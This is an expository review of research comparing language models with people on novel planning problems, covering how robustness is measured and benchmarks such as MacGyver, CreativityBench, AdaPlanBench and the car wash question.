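# Language models and people on unfamiliar planning problems posed in words

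## What makes a planning problem novel and how robustness is measured

A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of permitted actions. Solving it means finding a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. Examples include getting a sofa onto a roof and delivering forty parcels with six trucks. Computer scientists have written programs to solve such problems for more than fifty years. Since about 2020 they have also posed them in ordinary words to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large collections of it. The early models did badly, but some recent ones do very well. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly made problems, while the strongest specialised planning program in the comparison solved 234.

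The interpretation of such a result depends on how well the solver does on problems unlike any it has seen. A system that had stored many plans would do well on familiar problems, but its performance would drop far more on unfamiliar ones than that of a system that worked out its plans from the rules. People are a useful comparison because they also rely on habit, yet can often solve problems where habit doesn't help.

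### Planning problems and valid plans

Every action in a planning problem has conditions that must hold before anyone can carry it out and effects that hold afterwards. A plan is valid if each action's conditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with a function γ, which takes a situation and an action, gives the next situation, and has no value when the action's conditions fail. From a start s₀, the actions a₁, a₂, … produce s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is executable if all of these situations exist, and valid if the final one is also a goal situation.

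Whether a plan is valid under that definition doesn't depend on how sensible it sounds. A plan that reads well can still fail at its third step. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2023), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a valid plan by OpenAI's GPT-4 that moves a red block for no reason and takes six actions where four would do. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan is better, which usually means shorter. Most of the research on language models requires only a valid plan.

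The red block comes from Blocksworld, the field's standard puzzle. Blocks sit on a table or on one another. A single hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from the top of another, put a block down on the table, or stack it on another block. The hand holds only one block at a time, and it cannot take a block, or stack another on it, if that block already has something on top.

Suppose C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough to build the tower.

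| Action | Conditions that hold | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Hand empty, nothing on C | C in the hand, A and B on the table |
| Put C down | C in the hand | All three on the table |
| Pick up B | Hand empty, nothing on B | B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B in the hand, nothing on C | B on C, A on the table |
| Pick up A | Hand empty, nothing on A | A in the hand |
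| Stack A on B | A in the hand, nothing on B | A on B on C |

Six actions is also the fewest possible, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two. The puzzle is small, but Gerald Sussman described it in the 1970s because it caused trouble for planning programs of the time, which took the two halves of the goal one after the other. A program that put A on B first had to take A off again before it could put B on C, and one that put B on C first left A at the bottom of a pile of three. The solver has to start on one half by clearing A, switch to the other by putting B on C, and then return to the first by putting A on B.

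Researchers write such problems for computers in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. One file lists the actions with their conditions and effects, and a second gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A classical planner is a program that reads both files and searches for a plan. It treats names only as labels, so calling the blocks "fish" and the stacking "forgiveness" would not change its search. A validator is a simpler program that executes a proposed plan step by step and reports whether the plan works.

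A planning problem posed in words often has a formal version in PDDL. Valmeekam and colleagues use fixed templates to turn each formal problem into English, then turn the model's answer back into formal actions for checking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues keep the PDDL hidden from the model and use it to check every action. But nobody has written down all the conditions and effects that matter in an everyday problem like getting a sofa onto a roof, so researchers have had to ask people how good the plans for such problems are.

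### Text prediction and reasoning models

A language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns from one task, predicting the next word of a text. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. *Structured, flexible, and robust* (Collins, Wong and colleagues, 2022), which compares people with GPT-3, calls such models distributional because they learn the distribution of words in human writing. Asked for a plan, a distributional model produces the words that tend to follow such a request, and no separate part of it checks whether each step is possible, for example whether a hand is empty before it picks something up.

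A reasoning model begins in the same way. Its developers then train it further, usually by setting problems and rewarding correct answers, until it writes long working before it answers. It still produces text piece by piece, but the reward favours whatever working led to a right answer, including working that few people would have written down. The length also leaves room to track the blocks and back out of a mistake. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's working on some problems reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They also set their 360 problems to successive OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement they think is likely due to GPT-5's specific training for reasoning. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by experiment, and the two models surely differ in other ways.

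Collins and colleagues wanted to know how much of human thinking a system could pick up from the statistics of language alone, and GPT-3 was a fair test of that. A reasoning model that plans well in 2026 does not show that they were wrong, because its developers did not train it on those statistics alone. Instruct-GPT3 and GPT-4, which Valmeekam and colleagues tested, fall in between because OpenAI had trained them further to follow instructions, but not to reason at length before answering.

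### Ways for a problem to be unfamiliar

Researchers call a problem out of distribution when it is unlike the examples a model trained on, whether in wording, content, size or rules. They have made problems unfamiliar in several different ways.

A planning problem can be novel because its goal is rare. Collins and colleagues used goals that ranged from cleaning dirty dishes to getting a sofa onto the roof. The goal can also be ordinary while the experimenter forbids the usual means, so that the dishes must be cleaned without the things most people would use. A subtler method changes one detail of a well-known question so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, the usual series of crossings is unnecessary if the farmer's boat can hold the wolf, the goat and the cabbage all at once.

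A problem can also be novel in its size. The Blocksworld problems in *PlanBench* have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. A model may have seen many small problems but no large ones. Researchers can also create a renamed problem by replacing the names of actions and objects with unrelated words or random strings while keeping the logic the same. Finally, they can withhold the rules, so that the solver has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

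These manipulations do not all isolate unfamiliarity. A tower of 400 blocks is strange, but it also takes more work to plan, and classical planners fail on large problems too. Forbidding the usual means leaves fewer ways to succeed. A drop in a model's score on such tests therefore mixes the effects of strangeness and difficulty, and a human baseline (the measured performance of a sample of people on the same task) helps separate the two. Renaming isolates unfamiliarity better because the problem stays exactly as hard for a planner. It may be harder for a person, who has to keep a page of nonsense words in mind.

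A more basic difficulty is that outsiders can seldom check what a model was trained on. Developers gather a large part of the public web and much else, and few publish an inventory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and found them most secretive about training data and computing power. IBM, one exception, scored 95, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. California and the European Union now require developers to describe their training data, but only in summary, as Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. These laws help only a little, because a summary will not show whether the data included a particular puzzle.

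A test is contaminated when its problems, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. Recall can then be mistaken for planning. The usual precaution is to generate new problems, as Corrêa and colleagues did with 45 for each of eight puzzle types. This rules out a memorised answer to the exact problem but does not make the type of problem new. Blocksworld, for example, has been in textbooks for decades.

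Researchers can be certain that a problem is new to a model only if they control the model's training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models trained on so much text, and first examines a small-scale case, a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. Any typo then given to that model is almost certainly the first it has processed. For commercial models, "unfamiliar" nearly always means "probably rare in the training data", and someone has to judge how probable that is.

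### Robustness as a difference between two drops

Robustness is how little performance falls when a problem becomes unfamiliar, so one program can perform better than another and still be less robust. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example of two programs that label pictures. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, which uses pictures that differ from the standard set. The second scores 90% and 76%. The researchers call the first more robust because it loses 5 points while the second loses 14, even though the second scores higher on both tests.

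People are more robust than a model if their scores fall less from familiar to unfamiliar problems than the model's scores do. Statisticians call a difference between two differences an interaction, and Collins and colleagues tested for one. The result can depend on the units in which scores are measured.

In a made-up example, people solve 95% of the familiar problems and 85% of the unfamiliar ones, while a model solves 60% and 45%. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. People's odds fall from 19 (95/5) to about 5.7 (85/15), or about 30% of their original value. The model's odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.82, or about 55% of their original value.

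| Measure | People | Model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 15 | People |
| Share of successes kept | 0.89 | 0.75 | People |
| Failures multiplied by | 3 | 1.4 | Model |
| Share of odds kept | 0.30 | 0.55 | Model |

All four rows are calculated correctly from the same results. Psychologists have known about this problem at least since Loftus's *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), but *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) found that most of them had gone on to ignore it. The later paper borrows Loftus's example of a 100-kilometre drive, on which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves half an hour, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14 minutes. Similarly, ten points lost near the top of a percentage scale need not reflect the same loss of ability as ten points lost in the middle.

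The right scale depends on the question. Percentage points are suitable for measuring how many extra plans will fail on unfamiliar jobs. It is harder to compare whose planning ability suffered more, because nobody observes that ability directly. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, make this distinction for memory. Researchers can say that recall rates fell faster in one group than in another, but to make the same claim about memory strength, they need an argument for how strength turns into recall. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, advise researchers to state which scale they assume and, where several are defensible, to report them all.

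Some comparisons hold on any scale. If two solvers score the same on familiar problems, the one that scores lower on unfamiliar problems has fallen further on every scale. A model that beats people on familiar problems but loses to them on unfamiliar ones has also fallen further on every scale. The made-up case is close to the worst case for comparison, because people's entire fall lies above 85% and the model's lies below 60%, so a new scale can stretch one fall without changing the other. The comparison between the two picture-labelling programs is much safer. Their falls overlap, and the second program falls further in both percentage points and odds (the first keeps 0.75 of its odds, the second 0.35). To make the falls equal, a scale would have to give the single point between 75% and 76% as much weight as the ten points between 80% and 90%.

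Taori and colleagues also offer a way to compare solvers whose standard accuracy differs. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary picture-labelling programs on a shifted test against their accuracy on the standard test, using log-odds scales for both. The programs fell almost exactly on a straight line. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a program with standard accuracy x, then a program's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus β(x). A positive value means the program does better on the shifted test than its standard accuracy predicts. However, the method needs dozens of comparable systems to fix the line, and one sample of people and one model give only two points, which always lie on a line.

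### Floors and ceilings

Floor effects can also distort measures of robustness, because a solver near zero cannot fall much further, however badly the change affects it. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in their problems, GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved to none and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Counting lost problems makes GPT-4.1 look more robust, with 20 against 53, even though it lost every problem it had solved. Collins and colleagues suspected a floor effect in one of their own comparisons, where a language model and a rival system seemed to decline about equally, because the language model had reached zero.

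A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. If the familiar problems are so easy that people can solve nearly all of them with ability to spare, a real loss of ability on the unfamiliar ones may barely lower their score, and they will look more robust than they are. Ratings can also hit a ceiling, since a plan rated 7 out of 7 cannot be rated higher. The remedy is to choose problems on which every solver's score has room to rise or fall. This is difficult when solvers differ widely in ability, because a problem hard enough to challenge people may leave a weak model's score already at the floor. Even when scores stay away from both limits, conclusions can still depend on the scale used. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat floor and ceiling effects as one symptom of this problem, and show that it can produce conflicting conclusions from reaction times that are far from any limit.

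## Everyday plans written by people and models and rated by people

Despite these problems of scale, researchers usually use ratings to evaluate everyday plans, as Collins and colleagues did in 2022 to compare people with GPT-3. Later researchers have tried to define more precisely what makes a plan good, and some have asked for a choice with a single official answer instead of a plan.

### People and GPT-3 in 2022

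Collins and colleagues wrote 28 goals for the planning task and 28 scenarios for a second task, explanation. In each scenario, something unexpected happens, such as someone falling over without scraping their knees, and the writer has to say why. The researchers recruited 240 people online, 40 for each of three conditions in each task. Each person answered seven prompts, which gave ten answers per prompt in each condition.

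The first group could answer however they liked. A human tagger then listed the concrete nouns in their answers. The second group got the same prompts but could not use the most common noun on the list, and the third group could not use any of the nouns on it. Each ban added a few words to the goal, such as building a bookshelf without using wood. One person proposed a base of stacked cinder blocks with shelves of plastic sheet. Another, who had to stop a canoe from going over a waterfall without using a paddle, planned to paddle by hand towards a rock or branch and grab it. Some human plans were not as good, such as using a catapult made from a resistance band and a tree trunk to jump over a six-foot man without a trampoline.

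GPT-3 got the same prompts. Before each one, the researchers showed it a series of other prompts from the same condition, each followed by a person's answer, so that it would continue the pattern. The paper's main text reports that GPT-3 saw 12 examples for plans and 15 for explanations, while the supplement reports 15 for plans and 12 for explanations. The supplement is probably right, since it explains that the scenarios were longer than the goals, so fewer of them fitted into the prompt.

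The researchers collected 30 GPT-3 answers per prompt and asked 370 people how plausible it was that a human had written them. The researchers then dropped answers that scored 2 or less out of 7 and kept 20 per prompt. Human answers did not go through this screening, so the screening could only help GPT-3.

Another 393 people then judged the answers without knowing who or what had written them. A rater saw 20 answers to one prompt in random order, ten by people and ten by GPT-3, and gave each a single score from 1 to 7 for how good it was overall. Raters did this for three prompts, all from the same condition. The researchers analysed the scores with a regression that amounts to

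score = a + b·source + c·condition + d·(source × condition) + rater + prompt

where the source is either a person or GPT-3, and the last two terms allow for generous raters and easy prompts. The coefficient d is the interaction, on which the comparison of robustness rests.

People scored higher than GPT-3 in both tasks and all three conditions (all p < 0.001). The bans clearly affected the ratings of GPT-3's plans (p < 0.001), but the evidence that they affected the ratings of people's plans was much weaker (p = 0.03). In the explanation task, the bans clearly affected the ratings of both GPT-3's and people's explanations. GPT-3's ratings also fell more than people's at each step, from no ban to banning one noun and from banning one noun to banning all of them, and both interactions were strongly significant. These p-values indicate that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but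 they don't measure their size.

The researchers' second test of robustness used how common the goals were. The first group of writers had rated how often people try to achieve each goal, from daily to apparently impossible. As the goals became rarer, GPT-3's plans got worse by more than people's did (p < 0.001 for the interaction), although the explanation task showed no such effect. GPT-3's worst answers tended to involve physical facts. It struggled to plan how to get a sofa onto a roof, and in one explanation it said that blue dye did not show up on a carpet because the carpet was white.

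### Weaknesses in the 2022 design

Collins and colleagues wanted the bans to push GPT-3 beyond common human language. But the banned nouns came from what a handful of people thought of first, and for plans, the tagger used only the first four to seven writers per goal. Nobody checked how often the remaining solutions appear in the kind of text GPT-3 learned from. Students have long made shelves from cinder blocks, for example, and many web pages must describe them. The typicality ratings have the same weakness, because how often people do something is a poor guide to how often they write about it. Few people ever have to escape from quicksand, another of the goals, but survival guides explain how.

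This doesn't obviously bias the result against GPT-3. The bans removed people's own favourite answers, and removed GPT-3's only where the two coincided, so if anything they should have been harder on people. The wording of the bans is more of a worry, because a model that handles "without using" badly may use the forbidden item anyway, and its plan will then get a low rating even if it would otherwise have worked. The interaction may therefore partly reflect trouble with negative instructions, which is a real failing but different from being unable to find a second way to build a bookshelf.

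The single overall score adds to the uncertainty because a rater could mark a plan down for being unworkable, vague or badly written. Collins and colleagues say later work should separate accuracy, coherence and concision. The raters also saw human and GPT-3 plans side by side. If GPT-3's plans got worse under the bans, the human plans may have looked better by comparison, which would have hidden some of their own decline. The data can't rule this out because no rater scored plans from two conditions.

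The choice of scale also matters because the ratings of people's plans started higher and fell less than those of GPT-3's. The regression treats the step from 6 to 5 as equal to the step from 3 to 2, but nothing in the study shows that raters used the numbers that way. The finding that people wrote better plans than GPT-3 is therefore much firmer than the finding that they were more robust.

The later benchmarks of everyday planning described below used new problems instead of the 28 goals, so the result still covers only GPT-3. Repeating the study with a reasoning model would be inexpensive, and raters could score feasibility and style separately.

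### Improvised tools and impossible problems

In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) gave people and seven newer models a harder kind of everyday problem. The solver has a goal and a short list of objects, most of them designed for something else. In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The guest can use any of an iron, socks, a coffee mug, a notepad, a robe, an electric kettle, foil and a hairdryer, but the iron mustn't touch the food. GPT-4 proposed wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. People had the better idea of wrapping it in foil and ironing it.

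GPT-4 also wrote the problems, in three rounds. It first produced a plain problem, then gave some of the objects properties that ruled out an earlier solution, and finally added objects that were unlikely to help. Three people checked each finished problem. The checkers judged 1,306 of the 1,683 problems solvable and the other 377 impossible with the objects given. They thought that 1,073 of the solvable problems required using something in a way it wasn't designed for.

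To compare models with people, the researchers sampled 323 problems and recruited 252 people in Britain, who answered up to five each. Both people and models could either give a solution or explain why there was none. Three raters in the United States sorted each answer into one of six categories, three of which counted as correct: an efficient solution, a working but less efficient one, and a sound explanation of why the problem was impossible. These categories are clearly better than a single overall score because they distinguish clumsy plans that work from fluent ones that don't.

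| Answers | Efficient solution | Less efficient solution | Correctly called impossible | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random person per problem | 27.6% | 27.6% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| One GPT-4 answer per problem | 24.8% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| One Claude 2 answer per problem | 14.0% | 22.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
| People, averaged over several answers | 26.2% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4, averaged over several answers | 24.8% | 33.2% | 5.0% | 63.0% |

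The other five models, Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, got between 35.5% and 42.0% right, and people clearly beat all of them. People's lead over GPT-4 is much less secure, because the gap between one random person and one GPT-4 answer is about 2.7 points, roughly the standard error of a score near 65% on 323 problems.

On average, 58.0% of GPT-4's answers and 54.9% of people's were working solutions, efficient or not. GPT-4 was therefore slightly ahead on problems that could be solved, though people found more of the efficient solutions. Tian and colleagues suggest that people may have fallen behind on these problems because of functional fixedness, the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. People's overall lead came entirely from the impossible problems, which they correctly identified in 12.9% of answers, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4. GPT-4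 tended to offer a solution anyway, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it was trained to be helpful.

Claude 2 scored highest at recognising impossible problems, but another 26.7% of its answers misjudged whether the problem could be solved, mostly by giving up on problems that had a solution. People also made that kind of error more often than GPT-4, in 16.9% of answers against 8.7%. A greater willingness to give up may therefore explain part of people's advantage over GPT-4 on the impossible problems.

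The answer key for these problems also looks unreliable, especially on the part of the test where people beat the models. When Tian and colleagues took the best human answer to each problem, 88.0% of the problems had a working solution, so at most 12% could be impossible. Yet raters credited Claude 2 with correctly calling a problem impossible 16.5% of the time. Unless the percentages come from different sets of problems, the raters must sometimes have accepted both a solution and an explanation of why none existed for the same problem. The original checkers also sometimes disagreed about which problems were solvable (their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect).

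Pooling answers helped people more than it helped GPT-4. A majority of people were right on 79.3% of problems, while a majority of GPT-4's repeated answers were right on 73.3%. At least one person was right on 98.8% of problems, and at least one GPT-4 answer was right on 92.3%. People tended either to solve a problem well or to fail completely, while GPT-4 produced more answers in between. Familiarity also mattered, with people doing better on household problems and GPT-4 on gardening, farming and fishing. People were stumped when asked how to get rid of aphids with sprouting garlic, powdered eggshell and a few other things, but GPT-4 suggested a garlic spray.

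None of this measures robustness, because people saw only the finished problems. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all three versions of 200 problems. Its share of efficient solutions fell from 39.1% on the plain version to 34.7% and then 25.4%, while its share of unworkable ones rose from 24.0% to 35.7%. But the later versions were harder as well as stranger, and without people's scores on the plain versions, we can't tell whether their performance would have fallen less. GPT-4's part in writing the problems also complicates the comparison. It may have made the problems more natural for GPT-4 to read, but it also ruled out solutions that GPT-4 found easily.

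GPT-4's errors resemble GPT-3's. In 200 unworkable solutions by GPT-4, the most common fault was using an object in a way that couldn't physically work (42.4%). Other faults included using objects that weren't on the list (16.9%), misjudging space, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case (10.8%), and ignoring stated restrictions (9.5%).

GPT-4 could catch some of these errors when prompted to check its work. On 180 other solvable problems, the researchers had it check whether each step of its plan was physically possible and revise the plan until it found nothing to change. This reduced unworkable solutions by 9.7 percentage points. Having it first list what each object could be used for reduced them by only 4.3 points but increased efficient solutions by 6.5 points. Checking did not help Claude 2 or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Llama 2 labeled its first answer wrong every time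 and then changed it blindly.

### Choosing an object instead of writing a plan

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave young children, adults and several language models a problem and a few objects to choose from, rather than having people rate plans. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with a compass; a teapot, which has a round base to trace; and a stove, which is no use. Children and adults mostly chose the useful object. The models were nearly as good as people at saying which objects belonged together, but worse at choosing the useful one, with GPT-4 coming closest. The study clearly separates association from usefulness, but it is now mainly of historical interest, since all of its models came before reasoning models and choosing one object is only a small part of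 planning.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, built a much larger test on the same principle. They had GPT-5.2 describe 3,816 household objects and divide them into 26,238 parts, listing each part's properties and possible uses. The tip of a key, for instance, is hard and thin enough to open a sealed box. To make each of about 14,000 tasks, they picked one use of one part and had GPT-5.2 write a situation that called for it. A language model then compared the chosen part with the alternatives and removed any object that would do the job better. A solver reads the situation and a description of every object present, then names the best object and the best part of it.

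| Solver | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| Ten people, on 100 of the tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often find a plausible object but not the feature that makes it useful, and that strong general reasoning doesn't carry over to this kind of inventiveness. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because the ten people tested, all with a background in science or engineering, scored below the average model. The researchers attribute the low human scores to the effort of keeping so many written descriptions in mind. This is plausible, since people using an object such as a key in real life don't work from a written list of its properties.

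Another possibility is that the official answer was often only one of several good ones. GPT-5.2 agreed with it 18.2% of the time, even though it had generated the tasks. After giving their own answers, the ten people read the case for the official answer and rated its persuasiveness at 3.58 out of 5 on average. That is decent, but not very high for an answer meant to be the best available. Scoring against official answers is more exact than using ratings, but the answers themselves are debatable.

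Models did worse when the right use was rare and when there were more irrelevant objects, while people's scores changed less. The 2022 result was in the same direction. The comparison is weak evidence that people cope better with unusual uses, because people's scores were already low and had little room to fall, and dividing 100 tasks by rarity or number of objects leaves few in each group.

Asking for more structured reasoning made little difference here. On a tenth of the tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 14.2% to 14.0% when the prompt told it to work through the objects' properties and uses in order. On 100 of the 2023 problems, Qian and colleagues found that a similar prompt raised the feasibility of GPT-4.1-mini's plans only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. Their study partly repeated the earlier test on a newer model, but GPT-5.2 scored the plans and no people took part, so it cannot update the comparison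 with people.

### Plans revised under hidden restrictions

A person who plans to iron a suit may find that there is no iron in the house, and then that the suit's owner doesn't want heat near it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of replanning. It takes 307 household problems from the 2023 collection and removes the lists of permitted objects, leaving only the goals. It then adds two kinds of hidden restrictions: things missing from the house and things the user dislikes.

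The researchers made the restrictions from the tools that three language models used in their plans for each goal. They repeated this for up to three rounds, so that the models had to find new approaches each time. By the second round, which the main results use, a goal had on average about 20 missing objects and 22 dislikes. A final check removed restrictions that would have ruled out the known solution to the original problem, so every goal should still have had at least one solution.

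The model under test first receives only the goal. When its plan breaks restrictions, a simulated user reveals them, starting with the missing objects, and the model tries again. The exchange ends when a plan breaks no restrictions, or when the model goes two turns in a row without breaking a new one. Three other models then score the final plan from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, physical plausibility and whether it would achieve the goal. The plan counts as a success if it averages at least 4 on every quality.

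| Model | Final plan obeys all restrictions | Also passes on quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

Most models could find a plan that broke no restrictions, but the plan often no longer achieved the goal. When asked to repair a lamp's damaged wiring, GPT-5 ended up proposing to tie a bag over the plug, write a warning on it and put the lamp away in a box. To juice an orange, it proposed freezing the segments and letting them drip from a pair of chopsticks laid across a glass. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed clearing a blocked toilet by flushing ice cubes down it, even though ice floats.

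Forgetting the restrictions was not the main cause of failure. When Liu and colleagues listed every restriction revealed so far at each turn, the share of plans that obeyed them all typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Success also fell steadily as the researchers went from one round of restrictions to three. Each extra round made the task harder as well as less familiar, so this decline is not clear evidence of poor robustness.

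Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 formal puzzles than GPT-5 did, but it succeeded about half as often on these everyday plans. Skill at searching through exact rules may not bring a good sense of how everyday objects behave. The scoring could also account for some of the difference. With a pass mark of 3 instead of 4, GPT-5 succeeds 84.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.7%. With a pass mark of 5, the rates fall to 14.7% and 3.3%. GPT-5 leads at all three pass marks, but each model's success rate depends heavily on which one is used. In a check against human ratings, the model judges agreed with people least on physical plausibility and effectiveness, two of the qualities on which plans most often failed.

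Liu and colleagues report no human baseline. Their eight human annotators, all at PhD level, rated the models' plans and the simulated user's replies but did not attempt the tasks. It is therefore unclear whether a success rate of 67.8% is above or below what an ordinary person would achieve after learning that the house lacks an iron, a kettle and about twenty other things.

Adding people to the test would not make the comparison fair unless each solver's restrictions were drawn from its own first answers. Just as the bans of 2022 blocked what people thought of first, these restrictions block what language models tend to think of first, so many of them might rule out things a person would never have tried.

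## Familiar questions with one detail changed

Changing one detail of a well-known question so that the usual answer is wrong can make the question unfamiliar without making it harder. The new question looks like the old one but is often easier, and solvers should have little trouble if they work it out instead of recalling the usual answer. The design only works if the new question has one clear answer, which researchers haven't always managed.

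### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots about a trip to wash a car. The car wash was 50 metres away, and the question was "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking.

This planning problem requires almost no search. The goal is a clean car, and the car must be at the car wash to be washed, though the question doesn't state this. Walking moves only the person, while driving also moves the car. Most questions about short trips don't require moving the car, so the usual answer is to walk.

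Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the car wash question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 chose to walk. Over ten attempts each, five models always chose to drive, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. Another company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people online the same choice, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven models did better, although quick online polls are a rough guide to what people can do.

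Opper has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for adding context to prompts, the remedy its post recommends. But it published the full data, and academic researchers have since found the same failure. The results don't closely match the models' general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time, while the much newer GPT-5.2 was never right. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving four times out of ten, but only on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than a short drive.

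The question never says where the car is. This ambiguity may explain why some people said walk, but it is a poor explanation of the models' answers, which were mostly about fuel and the short distance. If the car were already at the car wash, driving there would not normally be an option. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tried a prompt which said that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts.

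Still, the car wash question may be less clear than it looks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, had people check a set of similar scenarios before testing models on them. At least four of five raters had to agree on the answer, and the wording had to seem reasonably natural. The car wash scenario appears, from its catalogue number, to be one of 15 that failed these checks even after a rewrite. The list of exclusions doesn't include the reasons, so the problem may have been the wording or the comparison version, in which the person only wants to buy a gift card.

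### Conditions treated as preferences

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly models leaned towards walking. They used seven open models, which outsiders can run themselves and whose probabilities they can read directly. For each question they computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word as its answer. A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and +2.3 means that walking is about ten times as likely as driving. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

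A condition in a planning problem is absolute. If the car has to be at the car wash, walking fails however short the distance, so s should be below zero at every distance. Six of the seven models instead preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Four of the seven show the pattern.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for the car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
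|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Every model leaned less towards walking when the car needed washing, but the purpose of the trip acted like one consideration to weigh against the short distance. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which always chose to drive, leaned further towards driving as the distance grew. It got the answer right largely because it had little preference for walking, even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away.

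Li and colleagues emphasise that the car wash and coffee curves have the same shape, with correlations of at least 0.80. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. The positive scores at short distances are much stronger evidence.

The method measures only the model's initial preference, because it reads the probabilities straight after the question, before the model has written any working. That preference may change with the format of the test. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six wordings of the question here, but it chose to drive only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, which asked for a reason as well as a choice.

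### Too little caution and too much

A model could pass the car wash test by always recommending the car. To catch this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A solver's selectivity is S = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is how often it takes the more demanding option when the condition applies and p₀ is how often it does so when the condition is gone. A model that always recommends the car has p₁ = p₀ = 1, so its selectivity is zero.

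| Solver | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied conditions that were absent more often than they missed real ones, so a test with only car wash questions would have made all of them look better than they were. Nine of the ten were also less selective than the human raters, but that comparison favours people because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of the five raters agreed.

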